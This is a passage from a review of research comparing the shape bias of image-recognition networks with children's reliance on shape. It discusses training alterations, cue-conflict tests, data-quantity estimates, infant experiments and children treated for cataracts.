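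Cai and colleagues write that the shape bias becomes even more pronounced with silhouettes, but their figures are mixed. The DINO transformer's accuracy on silhouettes rose from 51.1% with conventional training to 62.2% with the staged schedule. The DINO ResNet scored 46.7% either way, and the SimCLR ResNet's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 41.1%. The test had only about 30 silhouettes, so the rise amounts to about three pictures and the fall to about four, and neither is strong evidence.

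All these networks had much more trouble with silhouettes than children do. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a test with eight familiar categories in which toddlers recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures. They did worse with blurred pictures, so by this age they evidently use a clear outline better than a vague overall form. The SimCLR ResNet trained on the staged schedule recognised 74.6% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet but far fewer of the silhouettes.

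### Why the two studies found such different effects

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the contrast filter. Cai and colleagues changed only blur and colour, and when Lu and colleagues did the same, their network's score rose by 10 percentage points, from 34% to 44%. Although the scoring methods differ, this is much closer to the gains on SAYCam, which ranged from 0.1 to 9.3 points, than to DVD-B's 49-point gain on ecoset. The two studies' results for blur and colour may therefore be consistent.

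Cai and colleagues also used a weaker simulation of immature eyesight. Their strongest blur corresponds, by Lu and colleagues' formula, to an acuity of about 20/270, much better than a newborn's. Their staged schedule took up 30% of training, and the remaining 70% used pictures without simulated immaturity, leaving the networks plenty of time to learn textures. Of Lu and colleagues' three versions, the one whose simulated childhood lasted throughout training had the strongest shape bias. Cai and colleagues chose 30% because it gave the best recognition accuracy in their tests, but that may well be too short to produce the strongest shape bias.

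The training images may also have limited the gains. The SAYCam networks had about 35,000 frames from one child's life, many of them cluttered. Cai and colleagues note that they designed their method mainly for video with one large object filling the centre of the picture. Ecoset has more than 40 times as many pictures, and people chose each one to show a particular kind of object. A filter that removes texture can help a network learn an object's shape only if the picture shows that shape reasonably clearly.

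## Can architecture, training method or other data produce the bias without childlike input?

A network can develop a strong shape bias without childlike input. Simple alterations to ImageNet photographs have raised the cue-conflict score of a ResNet-50 from about 20% to 62%, and repainting the photographs so that texture no longer predicts the label has raised it to 81%. Replacing a CNN with a transformer has made less difference when the training was similar. A shape bias in a network trained on headcam video could therefore come from the training method.

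### Fifteen copies of one network

Chance alone makes networks differ in how strongly they favour shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of Inception, a CNN, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers tested them with photographs of objects from earlier psychology experiments, using a version of the triplet test with a colour match instead of a texture match.

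After training, the 15 copies chose the shape match on 63% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The average was 45% at the start of training and rose long before training finished. All the copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so accuracy did not predict which ones had the stronger bias.

The test had only 50 trials (ten sets of objects on five backgrounds), so the standard deviation of 4.9 points is only two or three trials. Still, if single runs vary this much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points (4.9 × √2), and a ten-point gap between two networks could easily be due to chance. The variation may be larger or smaller when shape competes with texture instead of colour.

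Differences in software and training routine can affect a network's shape bias more than chance does. Geirhos and colleagues' original AlexNet scored 42.9% on the cue-conflict test, the highest of their four networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) note that the same team later obtained 25.3% from an AlexNet built with different software and trained on random crops of the pictures. VGG-16 fell from 17.2% to 9.2%. AlexNet's apparent closeness to people was therefore not due to its design alone.

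### Cropping, colour and blur

Hermann and colleagues first tested whether CNNs find shape hard to learn. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small ones (the texture). AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer pictures and less training to learn the large letters than the small ones. These CNNs can evidently learn shape when the task requires it, so the researchers looked for the cause of the texture bias in how networks train on ImageNet.

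Random cropping is one cause of texture bias. Standard training cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and enlarges it to the full input size. A small crop of a cat may show only fur but is still labelled "cat", so texture remains a reliable clue while the outline often disappears. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's cue-conflict score rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the scores of three other CNNs rose by 5 to 9 points.

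The researchers then altered half of the training pictures at random by distorting their colours, blurring them or adding speckled noise. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Cue-conflict score | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
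| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of answers that matched either shape or texture stayed at about 60% from the first row to the last. The network's score therefore rose because it gave shape answers in place of texture answers, not merely because it had become worse at recognising texture. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points.

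When each was applied alone, noise raised the score most, to 30.7%, while colour distortion raised it to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Blur also did little in the experiments with simulated infant eyesight, where it ended early. The early end may not fully explain that result, because here blur continued throughout training and still had a small effect, although only half of the pictures were blurred.

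Hermann and colleagues chose these alterations partly because people see things in more varied light than most photographs show. Children do too, so the altered pictures are in some ways closer to a child's experience than the originals. But the training program applied the changes at random rather than in a developmental order, and the photographs were taken by adults and didn't reflect a toddler's choice of objects.

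### Training without labels

ImageNet's labels may also cause the texture bias. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and a network may have to use coat patterns to tell them apart. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 with several methods that don't use labels, then freezing most of the network and fitting a classifier to ImageNet's categories.

| Training method | Cue-conflict score |
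|---|---|
| Labels | 21.9% |
| Guessing how far a picture has been turned | 32.3% |
| Exemplar (matching altered copies of a picture) | 14.4% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's alterations to the pictures | 40.4% |

Guessing the rotation probably helps because many textures look much the same whichever way up they are. The last row suggests that SimCLR's lower texture bias does not come from removing labels. SimCLR distorts colours and blurs pictures as part of its method, and a network trained with labels and the same alterations scored slightly higher.

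The same alterations may account for part of the shape bias in headcam networks, many of which also learned from pictures with altered colours.

### Thirty-two ways to train a ResNet-50

In a larger comparison, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 32 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different methods. The ordinary version had a cue-conflict score of 22%. An adversarially trained network had the highest score, about 74%.

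Despite its 74% cue-conflict score, the network was worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 at recognising shape in another test that Kim and colleagues built. This test presents shape and texture in separate pictures, using ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture, a network gets 1 divided by the position of the right answer in its ranking, so it gets 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. On the shape pictures, the network averaged 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

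Eight networks trained with newer methods, which mix pictures together or mask parts of them, gave the opposite result. They averaged between 0.75 and 0.85 on the shape pictures, but their cue-conflict scores were between 19% and 22%, no higher than the ordinary network's. They also improved on most of the texture pictures, so getting better at shape did not give them a shape bias. This fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that modern training made ResNet-50 rely much less on local pieces of an outline.

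Kim and colleagues present their test as more reliable partly because its results match what they expected each training method to do, which is weak support because the expectations could be wrong. The test also never shows both cues in one picture, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue, not which one it follows when they conflict. Its results still show that a training method can raise the cue-conflict score without improving shape recognition, and vice versa.

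### Shape information that a network doesn't use

A network can also contain information about shape that has little influence on its answers. Hermann and colleagues showed cue-conflict pictures to AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They then trained one linear probe to name the shape from a network's responses and another to name the texture. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

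The probes identified the shape in 77.9% of the pictures and the texture in 65.6% from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9% from a late layer of ResNet-50. Yet the networks' own output matched the shape in only 19.3% of the pictures for AlexNet and 16.3% for ResNet-50. Shape was harder to decode from the layers nearer the output, which suggests that the last stages of processing discard some shape information.

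The shape probes had been trained on cue-conflict pictures labeled by shape, so they had learned to use shape when it conflicted with texture. The original networks had been trained on ImageNet, where shape and texture nearly always agree, so their training gave them little basis for choosing between the two. A shape bias may therefore require only that a network give more weight to shape information it already has.

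Tests of networks trained with DINO have given very different results. In Tartaglini and colleagues' triplet test, a ResNet-50 trained with DINO chose by shape on nearly 100% of trials with a white background. Kim and colleagues report a cue-conflict score of 16% for a ResNet-50 trained with DINO. The tests use different pictures and backgrounds, but the results may also differ because the classifier needed for the cue-conflict test gives little weight to the shape information in the embeddings.

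*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models that process both pictures and text are more shape-biased than the image networks inside them, and that prompts can shift their bias. The paper adds that a prompt can only select among the visual features that reach the language part of the model.

### Repainted photographs

A direct way to discourage a network from using texture is to make texture useless for predicting the label. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of more than 79,000. A cat might take on the brushwork of a seascape but keep its label and most of its outline.

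To check that small patches were no longer enough to identify the category, the researchers tested BagNet-9, a network that can use only small patches. After training on the repainted photographs, its top five guesses included the right answer for only 10.0% of them, compared with 70.0% for ordinary photographs. ResNet-50, which has no such restriction, reached 79.0% on the repainted photographs.

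Training on the repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's cue-conflict score from 22% to 81%, while adults score 96%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. The researchers began with weights already trained on ImageNet, so the new pictures changed an existing texture bias. The cue-conflict pictures were also made by style transfer, but Geirhos and colleagues used a different technique for them so that the network could not simply get used to one kind of repainting.

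The shape bias produced by unreliable textures depends on continued exposure to them. Kim and colleagues measured a shape-bias score of 37% in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary and repainted photographs together. After further training on ordinary photographs alone, the score fell to 23%, almost the same as for a network trained without repainted photographs. By contrast, the shape bias from Lu and colleagues' visual diet lasted after the pictures became clear. This may be because the diet came at the beginning of training, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

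Networks with higher cue-conflict scores make mistakes that are somewhat more like people's. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports how closely four networks agreed with people on which cue-conflict pictures they got wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was below 0.07 for the two networks that scored about 21%. It was 0.195 for one that scored 81.4%, which still leaves most of the pattern of human errors unexplained.

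### Line drawings first, photographs later

In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) removed colour and surface texture at the start of training. They converted the photographs in STL-10, a ten-category dataset, into line drawings. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify the drawings, then trained it on the original colour photographs.

On the seven cue-conflict categories that also occur in STL-10, this network gave a larger share of shape answers than one trained only on the photographs. Li and colleagues plot the result for each category but give no overall score, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other results. Accuracy on colour photographs also rose, from 68.8% to 73.6%, whereas training on repainted pictures had lowered it.

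A network trained only on the drawings classified 10.7% of the photographs correctly, about the same as guessing among ten categories. When the training order was reversed, with photographs first and drawings last, accuracy on photographs dropped to 13.4%. Chicks raised with line drawings also learned poorly, but they failed to recognise even familiar drawings from new angles, whereas the network trained only on drawings classified 62.6% of new drawings correctly.

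The network that began with drawings also had an extra stage of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the drawings. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the drawings with pictures in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian and Picasso. These helped the network learn from fewer photographs, but less than the drawings did. The researchers didn't report shape bias for networks that began with these pictures, so the gain in shape answers may not be specific to line drawings.

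### Convolution or attention?

Transformers can relate distant parts of a picture from their first layer onwards, which might help them learn overall shape. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) that vision transformers had a stronger shape bias than a ResNet. Both kinds of network had learned from the same two versions of ImageNet, but they differed in size and training details. The shape bias of both rose after further training on pictures with altered colours, blur and noise.

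Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, point out that comparisons with ResNet often put CNNs at a disadvantage, because transformers are usually trained with newer methods. They compared ConvNeXt, a more modern CNN, with a transformer of nearly the same size. Both were trained on the larger version of ImageNet and then the standard one, and both were 85.5% accurate. The transformer still had the stronger shape bias, but the gap was marginal between versions of the two designs trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

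This is a much fairer comparison, though the training methods were still not identical. Hermann and colleagues did keep the training settings the same when they replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation transformers use to relate parts of a picture. The network scored 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution. But each attention step covered only a small neighbourhood, so the experiment doesn't test the long-range connections that might give a full transformer its advantage.

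Recent tests show no clear-cut division between CNNs and transformers. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, a transformer and a ResNet-50 with modern training performed about equally well on pictures cut into small, shuffled squares. Newer CNNs kept between 22% (MobileNetV3) and 65% (ConvNeXtV2) of their accuracy, so results differed more among CNNs than between a good CNN and this transformer. In Aubret and colleagues' triplet test with new shapes, CNNs did better than transformers.

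Architecture can still limit shape bias. Kim and colleagues report cue-conflict scores of 5% to 7% for BagNets, which see only small patches of an image and so cannot classify by its outline, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A more brain-like design does not guarantee a human-like preference for shape. Hermann and colleagues tested three CORnets, which are modelled on the primate visual pathway, and found scores from 14.9% to 36.7%. The one that best matched brain and behavioural data scored 20.3%.

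### Very large networks

A very large network can have a strong shape bias even without special treatment of texture. Vishniakov and colleagues cite a shape-bias score of 87% for a transformer with 22 billion weights, roughly 250 times as many as each network they tested. The highest score among their own networks was 46.4%, for a transformer trained on the 400 million captioned pictures.

This is far more visual experience than a toddler has had, since looking at 400 million different pictures for one second each would take almost 13 years without sleep. Comparing the two scores also does not isolate the effect of scale, because the networks differ in training data and method as well as size.

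Captions are another possible cause. Vishniakov and colleagues found that the networks trained with captions scored 7 and 12 points higher than their counterparts trained with labels, but the captioned collection was much larger and more varied than ImageNet. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides some evidence that language can help on a smaller scale. Networks trained with language guidance relied more on shape than standard networks did on cue-conflict pictures made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

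### Which causes have researchers isolated?

The evidence is strongest for altering the training pictures. Hermann and colleagues kept the architecture, photographs and labels the same, and both the score and the number of shape answers rose step by step as they added alterations. Their SimCLR comparison also separates the effect of the alterations from that of removing labels, at least for one method. No comparison here isolates the effect of a transformer's long-range connections, a network's size or captions, because the training data or method changed as well.

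The visual diet experiment is among the better-controlled ones because it also alters ordinary photographs, and the diet raised the shape bias of nine architectures. Its highest scores are well above the 62% that Hermann and colleagues reached, but the scores are not directly comparable because Lu and colleagues report the median across categories, while Hermann and colleagues pool all the pictures. To find out whether imitating an infant's eyesight adds anything to random blur, noise and colour changes, researchers would have to apply both treatments to the same photographs and score the networks the same way.

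## What do the network results tell us about how children learn?

If a network develops a shape bias from some kind of input, that input can be enough to produce the bias in that type of learner, but this does not show that children learn the same way. Children differ from most networks in how much they need to see and which mistakes they make, and infants respond to overall shape well before they know many words.

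### What a successful network shows

Very different kinds of training have led to high shape scores, so we cannot infer from a high score how children learn. Repainting the photographs worked, and so did imitating infants' poor sensitivity to contrast. A transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on an enormous collection of photographs, scored 87% without either method. That is almost the same as children aged four to six, but nobody takes it as evidence that children learn the way the transformer did.

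A network that succeeds without some ingredient can show that the ingredient is unnecessary. Feinman and Lake's small CNN came to favour shape after training on 48 pictures, so a learner can do this from a few dozen named objects without already knowing that shape matters, at least when the objects are coloured polygons. Pandey and colleagues' networks grouped objects by colour before training and by shape afterwards, so a learner need not start with a preference for shape. Children might still be born with one, since evolution could have supplied something that a network has to learn.

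Failures are harder to interpret. If a network trained on headcam video relies more on texture than shape, the video may lack something children need, or the network may be unable to use the information the video contains.

Mistakes that a network shares with children are better evidence, because many kinds of learner can get a task right but fewer will make the same mistakes. Samuelson's network wrongly applied its shape bias to non-solid substances, and so did the toddlers she taught. Colunga and Smith used their network to make a new prediction about how toddlers name spills and smears, and the prediction turned out to be correct. The experiments with photographs and video have produced little evidence of this kind.

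### The same pictures for children and networks

Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. Fifty-two of the children and three of the adults took the cue-conflict test. The others tried to recognise photographs that were covered in black and white specks or distorted so that local details were jumbled. The procedure was much like Geirhos and colleagues' original test, except that the children pointed to an icon on a sheet and had no time limit. To keep the children interested, the researchers presented the task as training for a role such as spy or safari guide.

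The last column of the table averages the results for the two stronger levels of each distortion.

| Who classified the pictures | Cue-conflict score | Distorted photographs, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 88% | 43% |
| Ages 7–9 | 91% | 56% |
| Ages 10–12 | 94% | 57% |
| Ages 13–15 | 93% | 64% |
| Adults | 97% | 67% |
| VGG-19 | 8% | 13% |
| ResNeXt | 26% | 28% |
| BiT-M | 57% | 51% |
| SWSL | 56% | 49% |
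| SWAG | 45% | 66% |

(The paper's figures for SWAG are 45% shape and 65% texture, which add up to 110%, so its score may really be 35%.)

Children of every age tested relied heavily on shape, and the researchers found no sign that their strategy changed with age. But the youngest children were four, and the shape bias in naming usually develops between 18 and 30 months, so the test shows how strong the preference is once it has developed, not what produced it. The children also answered by pointing to icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape, as critics have suggested for adults.

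SWAG recognised distorted photographs about as well as adults did, but it had a much weaker shape bias. The networks and the children also probably didn't reach their correct answers in the same way. On photographs with specks, agreement on which pictures were misidentified was 0.36 between people of different ages but only 0.13 between networks and people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Young children were less accurate largely because they did poorly on particular categories. With undistorted photographs, the youngest group recognised aeroplanes nearly as often as adults did, but recognised clocks only 36% of the time, compared with 97% for adults. Huber and colleagues conclude that children gradually add categories without changing how they recognise things, and that they resist distortion essentially as well as adults by age five.

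The second conclusion is too strong. With the heaviest specks, four- to six-year-olds kept 43% of the accuracy they had on undistorted photographs, while adults kept 55%. With the heaviest jumbling, the figures were 38% and 55%. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* concludes from a review of earlier work that recognition in difficult conditions, such as clutter or odd lighting, does not become adult-like until at least age ten. The four- to six-year-olds still did much better than the networks trained only on ImageNet.

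### How many pictures has a five-year-old seen?

Huber and colleagues also estimated how much visual experience the children had. They treated each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, as a possible picture. Their youngest group averaged 5.13 years of age and, by their estimate, had been awake for 99.4 million seconds. Children of that age make about 2.56 fixations a second when they look at pictures, so:

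99.4 million seconds × 2.56 fixations per second = 254 million fixations

This is an upper limit, because a child who looks around a room sees nearly the same thing again and again. If the child sees a new picture about every second, the total is divided by 3, which gives 85 million. One about every nine seconds means dividing by 24, which gives 10.6 million. The lowest estimate divides by 60 and gives 4.2 million. The researchers describe this last rate as one picture a minute, but 60 fixations take only about 23 seconds. A new picture every minute would give 1.7 million.

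The waking time also looks too high. It implies the children had been awake for 14.7 hours a day since birth, but the paper gives 11.5 hours for the first year. Correcting this would lower all the estimates by perhaps 15%, which hardly matters when the highest is 60 times the lowest. Both corrections reduce the child's total, so they strengthen the case that children need relatively little data.

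A network's experience also depends on whether repeated pictures count. ResNeXt trained on 1.28 million photographs and went through them 90 times, so it processed 115 million pictures if repeats are included. That total falls between the two highest estimates for a five-year-old, yet ResNeXt did worse on distorted photographs, scoring 28% to the children's 43%. SWAG processed 7.2 billion pictures to reach the level of 13- to 15-year-olds, who had made at most 779 million fixations.

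BiT-M is an exception. It learned from 14 million different photographs, which is within the range for a five-year-old, and recognised 51% of the distorted photographs. Its total rises to 420 million if repeats count. The estimated gap in data between networks and children therefore depends on which network is used and whether repeats are counted.

For shape bias, the amount of data seems to matter less than what the learner does with it. By the higher estimates, ResNeXt had roughly as much input as a five-year-old, but its shape score was 26% instead of 88%. Lu and colleagues' strongest visual diet brought a ResNet-50 to 90% with 1.5 million photographs, each shown 300 times. A network can evidently acquire a strong shape bias without billions of pictures if something reduces its reliance on texture.

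Huber and colleagues suggest three reasons why children might learn more than networks do from less input. Children's experience is continuous and combines several senses. Evolution may have given them useful assumptions, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. They may also create extra training material by recombining memories in sleep and imagination. Huber and colleagues did not vary any of these factors, so their results don't show which of them matters.

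### Recognising things from their outlines

Preschoolers can also recognise objects from very little information. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (Ayzenberg and colleagues, 2025), children as young as three identified objects they saw for a tenth of a second. *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024), a shorter conference paper on this research, describes the design. Each of 128 children saw outlines that were complete, distorted or partly deleted, with a masking pattern before and after each one, and chose between two answers.

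Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline at every duration, including a tenth of a second. Three-year-olds did better than chance at every duration only with the complete outlines. They were above chance at just one of the longer durations with the distorted outlines, and at one with the partly deleted outlines. The youngest children's ability is therefore less robust than the later paper's summary suggests.

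For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on networks' embeddings of photographs and tested them on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier with between 5 and 300 training pictures and kept the best result, a choice that favoured the networks. Even so, the networks mainly matched the youngest children, and only at the fastest speeds or with partly deleted outlines. They rarely matched four- or five-year-olds. Networks whose later layers feed information back to earlier ones generally did better, as did networks trained on repainted photographs.

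The 2025 paper reports that some models reached the children's level, but only with more examples of objects than a child could experience. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) states that only models with that much experience outperformed the children. An outline contains no texture, so these results are good evidence that preschoolers use shape efficiently, but they don't show whether preschoolers prefer shape when texture is also available.

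Younger children took ModelVsBaby, the test that Indiana University describes, in which a toddler hears a familiar word and picks the matching picture from a small set. The toddlers recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures but did worse with blurred ones. They also found objects built from simple solid parts, and pictures that show only isolated patches, harder to recognise than silhouettes.

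Objects built from simple parts keep the original arrangement of parts but not the original contours, so the children's difficulty with them is further evidence that toddlers use the outline in some detail. Larger networks generally did better on the same test, but their results depended heavily on how the pictures were altered. *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* cites results suggesting that two-year-olds perform at about the level of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures.

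### Sensitivity to shape before speech

Infants respond to an object's overall shape long before they can name it. In *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022) tested 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months. They based the experiments on the "shape skeleton", a set of axes running through the middle of an object's parts, like a stick figure. Two dogs with different snouts and tails can have nearly the same shape skeleton.

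Each infant watched a video of one unfamiliar, rotating object until the infant's interest declined. The infant then saw two new objects whose parts had different contours from the original's. One kept the original skeleton and the other did not. Infants tend to look longer at things that seem new, and 25 of 34 looked longer at the object with a different skeleton.

Infants might have told the skeletons apart using only a rough description, such as "two parts below a third" instead of "two parts on either side", so a second experiment kept that description the same and slid one part halfway along the central one. Of 48 infants, 33 still looked longer at the changed skeleton. The infants could also tell the object with the same skeleton from the original, so they had noticed the new contours but treated objects with the same skeleton as more alike.

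The researchers tested four networks with a similar procedure. They trained a small additional network to reproduce each network's responses to the first object, then measured how much its errors rose for the new objects. All four networks beat chance in the first experiment, though infants did better, and none beat chance in the second. The four included a ResNet trained on repainted photographs and a ResNeXt trained on SAYCam, the same type of headcam network that chose by shape in 70% to 80% of triplet trials on a white background. The ResNeXt could match the contours of the parts but not their arrangement, so its high triplet score may depend on local pieces of shape.

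A program that compared only pixels beat chance in both experiments, so simple image similarity may account for some of the infants' behaviour. But the program did less well than the infants, and a model that computed the skeleton matched them best.

Brain scans show that some visual categories emerge even earlier. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake infants as they looked at three pictures from each of 12 categories. They obtained usable scans from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months. At two months, pictures from the same category produced similar patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex, which runs along the underside of the brain and is important for recognition. The overall pattern of similarities had a correlation with the adult pattern of 0.58 at two months and 0.65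 at nine months.

Another region that responds to objects, on the side of the brain, matured much later. Its correlation with adults was 0.12 at two months and 0.30 at nine months. So infants' brains do not seem to develop these categories in a simple sequence from early visual areas to later ones.

These scans are weak evidence about shape. Before looking for categories, the researchers subtracted the effects of colour, size and two simple measures of shape, elongation and compactness, so those features can't explain the similarity that remained. They did not subtract texture, and animals may have looked alike partly because of their fur. The infants' responses also resembled those of a deep neural network, which the researchers take to mean that infants could learn such features from what they see. This is another argument from sufficiency, so it doesn't rule out a contribution from built-in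 structure.

### What is left for names to teach

Ayzenberg and Lourenco present their findings as an alternative to the idea that object names draw children's attention to overall shape. Infants of this age understand about seven words, so they probably do not need a vocabulary to perceive overall shape. But unlike the dax task, the experiment did not give the infants a name to extend or test shape against texture or colour. It tested which of two aspects of shape, the skeleton or the contours of the parts, mattered more to them.

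The researchers also concede that they cannot tell from looking times whether a child judges that two things belong to the same category or only that they look alike. A child can perceive overall shape without expecting a new word to apply to things of the same shape. For example, the toddlers in the no-name group learned what their toys had in common but did not learn a general rule.

The infant findings therefore contradict a strong version of the vocabulary account, in which children learn to see overall shape by learning names. They fit a weaker version, in which children can already see shape and learn from names when to rely on it. They also make the weaker version more plausible, because children have less to learn. Feinman and Lake's network needed only 12 objects when its input already encoded shape, but 48 when it had to extract shape from pixels. If toddlers start with a good sense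 of shape, it is less surprising that they learned a general rule from just four made-up names.

Early sensitivity to shape weakens the evidence from vocabulary size, because good shape perception could lead to both a larger vocabulary and a stronger shape bias. This objection applies less to the training experiments.

### Where networks and children differ

Some differences between networks and children put the networks at a disadvantage, so the networks' failures are not good evidence about children. At 12 waking hours a day, SAYCam's 472 hours of video amount to about 40 days of waking life, and the 194 hours from the child S to about 16 days. CVCL was trained on only 61 hours, or about 1% of the child's waking time. A nine-month-old in the shape-skeleton experiments had already been awake for more than 3,000 hours. Infants that age have had a lot of visual experience, even though they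 have little experience with words or different objects.

Networks trained on video also can't choose their own views, which might limit what they learn about shape. *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* found that networks with a stronger shape bias for familiar objects were also more likely to treat a side view as the most typical view of an object (correlation 0.86). Toddlers begin to turn objects to show their full length at about the age when they develop the shape bias, perhaps because they too find such views typical. But none of the networks chose its views, so the correlation cannot show whether choosing them helps a child learn about shape.

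Other differences give networks an advantage, which makes their successes less informative about how children learn. For example, Feinman and Lake's CNN went through its pictures 400 times, though toddlers also see the same few toys day after day and may replay memories in sleep. Many networks are also trained on pictures with altered colours, which can make them rely more on shape.

Most of the networks were also trained and tested without words. Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge that their headcam network did not receive the named examples that psychologists think matter for the shape bias. Models that can follow a new word in a prompt have trained on far more language than children get. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) points out that children learn language from millions of words, while language models train on billions or even trillions.

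### Children treated for cataracts

Researchers can't ethically give one group of babies sharp vision and another blurred vision, but some children miss the usual early period of blurred vision for medical reasons. Dense cataracts at birth block patterned vision until surgeons remove them. By then the child's retina has matured, and the child may start out seeing more sharply than a newborn does.

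Children treated for congenital cataracts later have difficulty perceiving the arrangement of features in faces. The usual explanation is that they lacked visual input during a critical period. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (2018) proposes instead that their vision was too sharp when they began to see. On this view, a child who skips a newborn's blurry vision never fully learns to combine information over large areas.

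Network experiments make the proposal plausible. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* trained a modified AlexNet on blurred grey pictures for 100 passes, then on clear coloured ones for another 100. Across five training runs, this network had a markedly stronger shape bias than one trained on clear pictures throughout. The bias depended on a small part of the network. The researchers disabled first-layer filters, starting with those least sensitive to colour, and the bias disappeared before they had removed a quarter of the filters. Early blur and lack of colour may therefore have given the network coarse detectors that it kept using after the pictures became clear.

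If children developed in the same way, missing the early blur should weaken their perception of overall shape. The evidence from faces does not establish this for objects. In *Face specific identification impairments*, Verma, Tiwari and colleagues predict that late-treated children will have lasting trouble identifying faces but not objects. Trouble limited to faces would support the proposal as originally intended, but count against using it to explain how children come to name objects by shape.

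The effect of missing blur is also hard to separate from the effect of missing vision altogether. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* attributes late-treated children's difficulties with complex visual tasks to altered brain circuits, and notes that each additional week of deprivation in the first three or four months lowers later acuity. These children's sight is "too good" only compared with a newborn's, since they do not end up with sharp vision.

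Babies with dense cataracts also miss many hours of visually simple scenes. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* reports that scenes with simple, sparse edges make up about 44 minutes of every hour of young infants' head-camera video, or some 528 hours by three months of age. These scenes might matter as much for learning about shape as the blur does.

A finding about illusory contours, which are edges people see where none are drawn, is more closely related to object shape. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* describes an experiment in which people treated for congenital cataracts were less likely to detect these contours automatically if they had gone without patterned vision for more than five or six months. The original researchers concluded that deprivation impairs the ability to bind visual features together. But later surgery also gives the retina more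 time to mature, so the early-blur proposal could explain the result equally well.

Some abilities seem to develop even after late treatment. Vogelsang and Gupta (2025) report that children treated late still developed a form of hyperacuity, the ability to detect differences finer than their ordinary visual resolution. It was weaker than in children with normal sight, but it shows that the brain can still learn to combine visual information late in childhood.

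Simple shape perception can recover very quickly after eye surgery. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, two children born with cataracts in both eyes felt a shape and then pointed to the one that looked the same. Within a week of surgery, each was right on 9 of 10 trials, where guessing would give 5. This is slight evidence, because there were only two children and they may have had some sight before the operation. They had also probably handled objects for years, so touch could have taught them a good deal about shape before they could see it clearly. A network trained only on pictures can't learn about shape from touch.
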